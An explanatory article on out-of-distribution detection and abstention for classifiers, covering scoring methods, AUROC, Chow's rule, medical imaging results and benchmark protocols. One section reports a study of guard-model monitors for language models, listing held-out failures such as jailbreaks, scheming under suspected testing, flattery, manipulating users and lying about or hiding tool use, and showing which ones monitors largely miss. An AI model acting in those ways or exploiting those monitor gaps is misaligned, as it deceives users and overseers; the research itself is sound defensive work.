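# Abstaining on out-of-distribution inputs: why deployed classifiers need it and how to compare detectors fairly

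## How a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine learning model's training data, so that the surrounding system can decline to act on the model's output. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier normally relies on the assumption that every input in use comes from the same distribution as the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their example, users of a food classifier break the assumption by uploading selfies. The classifier has no label for a face, so without some further mechanism it labels the selfie as one of its dishes.

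A detector lets the system abstain, which means giving no label and either refusing the input or passing it to a person or a fallback procedure. The name "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2017, according to the same survey, though an older literature on "open-set recognition" has nearly the same goal.

### From an image to a label

Suppose a neural network that classifies photographs as cat or dog receives a clear photograph of a dog as a grid of pixel values. The layers before the final one turn this grid into a list of numbers called the embedding, or the features. The part of the network that computes the embedding is the backbone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-18 network for small photographs, and its embedding has 512 entries.

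The final layer converts the embedding into one raw score per class, the logit. In the notation of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, with *f*(*x*) for the embedding of input *x*, the logit of class *c* is

$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ is a list of weights, one per feature, and $b_c$ is a constant. A feature with a large positive weight for "dog" pushes the dog logit up; a feature with a weight near zero hardly affects it. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

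$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the dog photograph yields a logit of 5 for cat and 9 for dog. The exponentials are about 148 and 8,103, and dividing each by their sum, 8,251, gives probabilities of 1.8% for cat and 98.2% for dog. The classifier returns dog, the label with the larger probability.

The denominator sums over only the known classes, so the probabilities add up to one for any input. If both logits were −50, the exponentials would be tiny, but dividing each by their sum would still give 50% for each class. With *K* classes, the most probable class always gets at least 1/*K*, which is half when there are two. The 98.2% therefore compares dog only with cat and does not give the probability that the photograph contains a dog.

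In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) describe a network with a thousand classes that labels a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unknown kind of fish "hammerhead". They report that the network spreads its probability thinly over the known classes for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. They attribute such high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into near-certainty.

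### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. Most benchmarks use a definition that is easier to apply, in which an image is ID if its correct label is on the classifier's list and OOD if it is not. The two definitions agree for many images, but not all.

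The cat-and-dog classifier might receive three more photographs: a wolf, a badly blurred dog and an aeroplane. The wolf and the aeroplane exhibit semantic shift, a change that brings in classes the classifier does not know, so none of its labels is right. The blurred dog exhibits covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the correct label among the known classes. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, *P*(*X*). Semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, *P*(*Y*), and also *P*(*X*), since new kinds of object bring new images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and gives a practical reason to detect each. A driving system needs to flag a bicycle if it has no such category, and it needs to flag nightfall because its accuracy may drop even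 though the categories are familiar.

A blurred picture of a dog is hard to label as ID or OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about forty methods, defines a distribution mathematically as OOD if nearly all of its mass lies where the training distribution has almost none. Heavily blurred dogs would meet that definition if the training set held only sharp pictures. But the benchmark counts a blurry dog as ID, because "dog" is still the right answer. This choice affects detectors' scores. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors respond strongly to appearance and can easily mistake such images for OOD ones.

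OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. The wolf is near-OOD because it closely resembles a known class, and the aeroplane is far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sort test sets by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet-1K, a larger collection with a thousand varied classes, has no such obvious division, so they group its test sets by how difficult they are for detectors. Low scores on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore partly a result of how the sets were grouped.

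### Five scores

A detector is a score plus a threshold. The score *S*(*x*) measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the system abstains when *S*(*x*) reaches a threshold λ:

$$\text{abstain if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise return the label}$$

The five scores below are all post-hoc, meaning an engineer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. None of them requires OOD examples, although some other methods train on them. Here a high score always means that the input is unfamiliar, though papers often use the opposite sign.

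Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, which takes the maximum softmax probability and reverses it:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

A classifier can treat an input as unfamiliar when no class is clearly more probable than the others. This works if the highest class probability is generally lower for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones, even if it is not an accurate estimate of confidence.

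Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skip the softmax and use the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c z_c$$

When a classifier has many similar classes, its top softmax probability can be low even for a familiar input. A photograph of an ordinary dog, for example, may fit several breeds about equally well, and the softmax then divides the probability among them. Logits don't have to sum to a fixed total, so several can be high at once.

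The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The sum is the denominator of the softmax, which the softmax uses for division and then discards. One large logit dominates the sum, so energy behaves like a smoothed version of the maximum-logit score. (The general formula includes a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.)

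Invented logits show how these three can disagree. The table gives familiarity, so high numbers mean "looks like the training data".

| Photograph | Cat logit | Dog logit | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 9 | 98.2% | 9 | 9.02 |
| Aeroplane | −3 | 1 | 98.2% | 1 | 1.02 |
| A cat and a dog together | 9 | 9 | 50.0% | 9 | 9.69 |

Each of the aeroplane's logits is 8 lower than the dog's. Subtracting 8 from every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^{-8}$, which cancels in the softmax, so the two photographs get the same probabilities. No threshold on the softmax probability can separate them, but a threshold of 5 on the maximum logit or the negative energy can. The photograph with both animals has the lowest possible softmax probability, so a threshold on that score can flag it, whereas the other two scores place it with the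 familiar inputs.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the two kinds of evidence level and sharpness. Level is the largest logit, and sharpness is the largest logit minus the average logit. The dog and the aeroplane have equal sharpness (2) but different levels (9 and 1). The maximum softmax probability reflects sharpness but not level. Liu and colleagues show this algebraically, since the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. This is 9 − 9.02 for the dog and 1 − 1.02 for the aeroplane, both −0.02, because the overall height of the logits cancels.

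Real networks produce such pairs. Liu and colleagues show a network that gives a CIFAR-10 image a softmax probability of 1.0 and an OOD photograph of a house number 0.99, while the images' negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) likewise found that softmax normalisation noticeably weakens the detection of unknown classes, and that the length of the embedding alone performs remarkably well as a score.

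Familiar inputs tend to produce a high logit level, but they don't always. Training on a labelled image raises the correct logit relative to the others, which gives some reason to expect this tendency. But the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's softmax probability, depends only on differences between logits, as the softmax does. Adding 8 to every logit would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly tie a high level to familiarity.

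All three logit scores can miss the wolf, because its muzzle, pointed ears and fur may push the dog logit as high as a real dog's would. *COSTARR* (2025) describes this as the "familiarity hypothesis", under which scores based on logits or softmax tend to reject an unknown input when familiar features are missing, and fail when unexpected features are present. An unexpected feature contributes little to a logit if its weight is close to zero.

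The two remaining scores therefore read the embedding itself, before the final layer has weighted it. Lee and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which requires some preparation. They pass the training images through the network, compute the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how widely embeddings spread around their class average in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the closest class average, adjusted for that spread:

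$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose an embedding had only two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the dog average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 2 units away along the second feature scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because dogs vary much less along that feature.

The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on real embeddings and found that the classes were not Gaussian. Their alternative, the *k*-nearest-neighbour distance, drops the assumption. It first scales every embedding to length one, $u(x) = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, then measures the distance from the new input to every stored training embedding, sorts the distances, and takes the *k*-th smallest:

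$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest training embedding. An input is unfamiliar if its *k*-th closest training example is far away. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50. Scaling the embeddings to length one is essential to their results, which is curious because it discards length, a good score on its own. The neighbour distance requires the system to keep the training embeddings in memory, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and a matrix.

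Sun and colleagues compared two scores on the same CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds that let 95% of ID images through. The neighbour distance missed 29% of OOD images on average, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five test sets, including house numbers, where it missed 9% against 28% for the neighbour distance. It did much worse on the other two, including Places365, a set of scenes, where it missed 84% against 48%.

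A method's name may also cover steps beyond its formula. Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, again accepting 95% of ID images. The plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5% of the OOD images. Perturbing each input slightly and combining distances from several layers raised this to 96.4%.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs on which the detector abstains, and the catch rate is the share of OOD inputs on which it abstains. An operating point is a threshold and the two rates it produces. Ten inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, with invented nearest-neighbour distances, show how the rates move.

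| Input | Status | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, sitting | ID | 0.10 |
| Cat, sitting | ID | 0.15 |
| Dog, running | ID | 0.20 |
| Cat, asleep | ID | 0.30 |
| Wolf | OOD | 0.35 |
| Cat, seen from above | ID | 0.40 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.55 |
| Blurred dog | ID | 0.70 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.90 |
| Teapot | OOD | 1.10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector abstains on the fox, the aeroplane and the teapot, a catch rate of three in four. It also abstains on the blurred dog, a false-alarm rate of one in six. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches the wolf too, but it also adds a second false alarm, the cat seen from above. Raising it to 0.80 removes every false alarm, but the detector then accepts both the wolf and the fox as pets.

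Engineers usually set the threshold from ID data alone because they do not know which OOD inputs will come. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the steps: choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate α, computing the distance score for *n* reference inputs, sorting the scores from low to high, and placing the threshold at position *n*(1 − α). With 10,000 reference images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th score. This fixes the false-alarm rate for inputs like the reference ones, but the catch rate still depends on which OOD inputs arrive.

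To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC can be read more simply as the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. It is 50% for chance performance and 100% for perfect separation.

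The ten inputs contain four OOD and six ID examples, which make 24 OOD-ID pairs. The wolf outscores four of the ID inputs, the fox five, and the aeroplane and the teapot all six. That makes 21 correct pairs out of 24, an AUROC of 87.5%. If we count the blurred dog as OOD because the training set contained no such picture, 24 of 25 pairs are correct and the AUROC rises to 96%, even though the detector and all the distances are the same.

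AUROC depends only on how a score orders inputs, so a score can have a high AUROC even when its values are misleading. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average probability of 91% still reached an AUROC of 90% in separating noise from digits, because real digits usually received even higher probabilities.

Another common metric, FPR95, is the error rate at the threshold where the detector recognises 95% of the positive class, though papers differ on which class they call positive. FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

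Zhang and colleagues tested all five scores on the same classifiers, one set for CIFAR-10 and one network for ImageNet-1K. Their AUROC results, in percent, are below.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
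| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

The maximum logit and energy perform almost identically here, as their formulas suggest. Both improve on the softmax score by about four points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K but by almost nothing on near-OOD ones, so the level of the logits seems to help more when inputs are very different from the training data. The neighbour distance leads on CIFAR-10 but drops to fourth of the five on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis distance does respectably on CIFAR-10 but is barely better than chance on those images.

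## Why a deployed classifier should be able to decline

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong label does, how much inconvenience an abstention causes and how often OOD inputs arrive, so a high AUROC is not enough to justify it. A missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary second look by a dermatologist. Labeling a wolf as a dog in a photo album does little harm, and users might find constant requests for help more annoying than an occasional mistake.

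### Chow's rule

The usual way to weigh these costs is older than deep learning. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for rejecting inputs when the system knows the true probability of each class. Let an error cost $C_e$, an abstention $C_a$ and a correct label nothing. Answering then has an expected cost equal to the probability of error times $C_e$, while abstaining always costs $C_a$. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

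$$P(\text{error}\mid x) > \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

If an error has a loss of 10 and an abstention a loss of 1, the system should abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%, which is when the most probable class has a probability below 90%. For the photograph that the cat-and-dog classifier labelled "dog" with 98.2% probability, answering has an expected loss of 0.18, so the system answers. For the photograph with both animals, where the probability is 50%, answering has an expected loss of 5, so the system abstains. If the loss from an error were only twice the loss from an abstention, the limit would be 50%, and a classifier with two classes would never abstain.

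In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the common workaround of plugging the classifier's own estimates into the formula. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

Separate thresholds can correct for a classifier that is somewhat overconfident about one of its known classes, but they help much less with an input from no known class. Suppose the classifier labels the wolf "dog" with 99% probability. Under Chow's rule, the expected loss from answering is then 0.1, so the system answers. But "wolf" is not a known class, so any label is wrong and the actual loss is 10. To make the system abstain on this wolf under the same rule, an engineer would have to require more than 99% confidence, and the system would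 then also abstain on the ordinary dog at 98.2%.

The inequality still holds for the wolf, whose true probability of error is 100%, but the estimate of that probability is wrong because the softmax leaves no probability for "something else". A detector supplies some of this missing information, and some rules combine it with the ordinary risk of error.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network must give 99% confidence to some OOD inputs. A ReLU unit passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are $z = Vx + a$, where the matrix *V* and the constants *a* are fixed.

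If an input *x* is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others widens without limit, and the softmax turns this gap into a probability approaching 100%. For example, if the logits were α for "cat" and 2α for "dog", the probability of "dog" would be 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

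This holds for almost any starting input, and Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option based on the classifier's confidence will not catch these cases. They also note that the theorem is limited because pixel values have a maximum, so a scaled image soon stops being valid. To test whether the problem persists for valid images, they scaled random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

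Ordinary OOD images cause a milder version of the problem. The paper's CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains other objects. Confidence is lower on the OOD images, but 80% is still high when every available answer is wrong.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied this drop and found a more reassuring pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards the constant prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% each. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches and product reviews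 by new users.

One proposed explanation for why networks tend to make cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs is that their weights respond mainly to the directions in which training examples vary. An unfamiliar input's internal representation lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants largely determine the output. These constants tend to add up to the cautious prediction.

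The two results are compatible because they concern different ways an input can differ from the training data. Scaling an input makes its signal larger, whereas blur or an unfamiliar style tends to make it smaller. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to their pattern. Images deliberately altered to mislead a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. One type of noise did the same to a network that estimates age from faces, perhaps because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. Their study concentrates on covariate shift, so it is less informative about new classes, such as wolves, than about altered images of known classes, such as blurred dogs.

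Even when a classifier's predictions drift towards a cautious constant on unfamiliar inputs, the drift does not make it abstain. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained, however distorted the images, because it returns its top class even when that class has a low probability. They then trained a network to predict the reward of each option, including abstention. With ten classes, this network's cautious constant is a predicted reward of −3.5 for every label (a 10% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of −4) and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining becomes the best option as its predictions drift towards that constant. This network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and it earned a higher reward on them than the standard classifier.

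### What abstention saves

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are OOD, and correctly labels 94% of the 950 ID inputs. Each error carries a penalty of 10, and each abstention a penalty of 1. The detector catches 80% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs, regardless of whether the classifier would have labelled them correctly.

| | Number without detector | Cost | Number with detector | Cost |
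|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs that receive a label | 50 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| ID inputs that receive a wrong label | 57 | 570 | 54.15 | 541.5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Total | | 1,070 | | 729 |

The detector lowers the total by 341, or about a third. The 40 OOD inputs it catches save 9 each, or 360 in all, and the false alarms add back only 19. A false alarm adds an average of 0.4 to the total instead of 1, because 6% of the flagged ID inputs would have been errors, which add 10 each.

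More generally, let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, *c* the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *e* the classifier's error rate on ID inputs. The average saving per input is

$$\pi\, c\,(C_e - C_a) \;-\; (1-\pi)\, f\,(C_a - e\,C_e)$$

Here that is 0.36 − 0.019 = 0.341. Setting the expression to zero gives the OOD rate at which the detector does as much good as harm, about 0.28%, or one input in 360. Below that rate, abstaining does more harm than good.

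The result depends on the cost of an abstention and the classifier's accuracy. If each abstention cost 5 instead of 1, the total cost with the detector would be 1,079, slightly more than with no detector, even though 5% of inputs would still be OOD. If the classifier were right on less than 90% of ID inputs, the second term would change sign, and even flagging ID inputs at random would save money. That would be a reason to doubt the classifier, but weak evidence of the detector's quality.

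### Skin diseases missing from the training data

OOD inputs are common in dermatology because many skin diseases are too rare for a classifier to learn individually. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on an international competition in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 magnified images of skin lesions covering eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included other conditions, which the algorithms were supposed to assign to a ninth category, "not trained".

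Across all submissions, the median accuracy on this category was 1%. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images from unseen categories as malignant, and Combalia and colleagues warn that such mistakes would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. These errors are easy to overlook. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, a later study that used the same test set, kept only the 6,191 images with one of the eight known diagnoses, so its accuracy figures leave out a quarter of the original test.

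Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, built a detector for the problem. They used 14,427 cases photographed with ordinary digital cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 most common conditions as known and the other 199, each with fewer than 100 cases, as OOD. In an earlier study of such cases, rare conditions made up about 20% of the total, far above the break-even rate in the worked example.

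The researchers split the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, so that the test contained only diseases the network had never seen. Their method gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own class and sums the probabilities of these classes to get the unfamiliarity score. A second term in the training loss trains the network to separate common conditions from rare ones as groups, which should help with new rare conditions.

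A network trained only on common conditions reached an AUROC of 72.1% using the maximum softmax probability and 68.1% using the Mahalanobis distance. Putting all the rare training conditions into one "reject" class raised the AUROC to 75.6%, and the new method raised it to 79.4%. Accuracy on the common conditions also rose, from 69.1% with the ordinary classifier to 74.0%. But giving the group term ten times as much weight reduced accuracy to 50.5%, so training a network to recognise unfamiliar diseases can make it worse at diagnosing the ones it knows.

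With an AUROC of 79.4%, a detector still rates a common condition as more unfamiliar than a rare one in about one in five comparisons. In *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy and Ren (2022) therefore also estimate the penalty for mistakes, assigning 1 to any wrong diagnosis, 0.5 to abstaining on a common condition and 0 to abstaining on a rare one. Their method had a lower estimated penalty than the single reject class at every threshold they considered. The penalties are rough, as Guha Roy and Ren acknowledge, and assigning 0 to a correct abstention leaves out the work of the doctor who then has to make the diagnosis.

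### Silent failures in medical imaging

A classifier can also fail on diseases it has learned, for example when a new hospital uses a different scanner. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, call an error silent when the system also assigns it high confidence, because nothing then prompts a person to check. They tested nine ways of computing confidence on chest X-rays, skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. The tests included corrupted images, images from new sources, and disease variants missing from the training data.

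To measure silent failures, they ranked predictions by confidence, removed the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the error rate of the remaining predictions over all steps. A low figure means the classifier makes few errors or gives low confidence to the ones it makes. The results below are in percent and use the maximum softmax probability as confidence.

| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New source | New disease variants |
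|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

The skin-lesion classifier only had to decide whether a lesion was benign or malignant, and on familiar types of lesion its errors rarely got past the confidence filter. On two types missing from its training data, about half of the predictions that passed the filter were wrong on average. Even with the best of the nine confidence scores, 45.5% were wrong. None of the scores beat the maximum softmax probability across all conditions, and Bungert and colleagues conclude that current systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

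These results strongly support abstention, but also show that it is hard to do well. All nine scores measure confidence, so the study does not show whether distances between embeddings would have detected more of the errors.

The same problem occurs with patient records. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that predictions were worse for OOD patients in two applications: comparing the quality of intensive-care units and predicting which patients will fall. Existing detectors identified obviously unusual patients but were less reliable when the differences were subtler.

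### Guard models for language models

Developers of language models often use a second model, called a guard model, to flag unsafe conversations. It classifies each conversation as "safe" or "unsafe", so one of its labels is correct even for a new kind of misbehaviour. It may still label that misbehaviour "safe" if its training data contained nothing similar.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detectors can help. Existing guard models have seen so many kinds of failure that a new kind is hard to find, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. These included jailbreaks (prompts that circumvent a model's safety training), extreme flattery, and scheming by a model that suspects it is being tested.

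They combined the guard model's score with one or two OOD scores. The two OOD scores were the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's internal activations, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a conversation. They chose the weight of the OOD score without using any of the seven test sets, and set every threshold to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations flagged with a 9-billion-parameter guard model.

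| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen in training | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
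| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Average including the kinds seen in training | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The guard model alone caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on, but an average of only 31% across seven new kinds. Adding detectors raised the average for the new kinds by 5 to 8 percentage points. Feng and colleagues report a gain of 4 to 7 points because their average also includes the familiar kinds. The detectors added up to 24 points for jailbreaks but almost nothing for insecure code or deception about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a single false claim about a tool hardly changes it.

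A gain of this size is still useful when the alternative is building a larger guard model. In another family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7% over new and familiar kinds together, about the same as the 36.0% that a 32-billion-parameter model averaged without them. But the benefit depends on how many false alarms a developer will tolerate. The detectors added just 1 to 2 points to this kind of average when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 0.5% of safe, familiar conversations, and 4 to 12 points when they allowed 2%.

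### Reviewers and lost answers

Every abstention either creates work for someone or leaves a user without an answer. In the worked example, the detector flags 87 or 88 inputs per thousand, and the classifier would have labelled about 45 of them correctly. So even with a fairly good detector and plenty of OOD inputs, about half of the reviewers' work adds nothing. At the break-even OOD rate of 0.28%, the detector flags about 52 inputs per thousand. Only two of these are OOD, and the classifier would have labelled 47 correctly.

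The example also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, which is optimistic for unusual cases. Combalia and colleagues asked 18 dermatologists to classify images from the same competition. The dermatologists were right 26% of the time on diseases missing from the training data, compared with 6% for the algorithms. If reviewers were also right on only 26% of the 40 OOD inputs that the detector catches, and each mistake cost 10, the total cost would rise from 729 to 1,025, erasing most of the saving. Dermatologists would probably do better in a clinic, since they can examine the patient, order a biopsy and take the detector's warning into account.

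False alarms also affect some users more than others. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language their detectors had not been trained on. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added instead. The detector worked as designed, since the conversations were unfamiliar, but a system that blocked every flagged conversation would have been nearly useless to Swahili speakers. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering the average catch rate on unsafe conversations. However, a developer has to notice which group of users the system is turning away before applying this fix.

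## The view that a detector should catch unknown classes

Most benchmarks, including OpenOOD v1.5 by Zhang and colleagues, count an image as OOD when its correct label is not one of the classifier's classes. Later papers often adopt this rule. For example, *COOkeD* (2025), which builds a detector from an ensemble of classifiers, counts images with covariate shift as ID because the classifier should be able to label them.

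### Why the label should decide

The label rule depends only on the image and the list, so every detector has to find the same images. Suppose an image instead counted as OOD whenever the classifier mislabelled it. If two classifiers labelled the same 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and one got 50 wrong and the other 200, their detectors would have to find different images. A higher AUROC for one detector might then mean only that its classifier's mistakes were easier to detect.

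Zhang and colleagues use this argument against a benchmark by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, which sorts OOD images into difficulty levels using the scores of the detector under test. Two detectors therefore get different images at the same level, which makes their results hard to compare.

The rule also fits human judgement, since a person sorting photographs of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. A system usually withholds the label when its detector flags an input, so a detector that reacts to blur cancels any ability the classifier has to recognise blurred dogs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the example of a system that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from one source's chest X-rays and then receives X-rays from other hospitals. If the detector flagged every image from an unfamiliar machine, the system would be of little use elsewhere.

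*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes current detectors but accepts part of this case. It grants that many applications may need a classifier that handles mild covariate shift more than they need a detector that reports it. Engineers design networks and alter training images to keep predictions the same when an object moves or the lighting changes, so using those predictions to signal such changes works against the design.

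Finally, unknown classes need a different remedy from ordinary errors. More pictures of blurred dogs may teach a classifier to recognise them, but a classifier without a wolf class cannot answer "wolf" however many dog pictures it is trained on. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, note that finding new classes is useful for collecting data and for systems that keep learning after deployment.

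They also describe a case where the rule is less clear. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is OOD by the label list, but for this classifier it could equally be an unusual example of the "animal" class, because the label list does not determine which distinction the network has learned.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

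Zhang and colleagues apply the label rule to four ID data sets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, small enough for repeated training.

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
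| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | Same as for ImageNet-200 | None |

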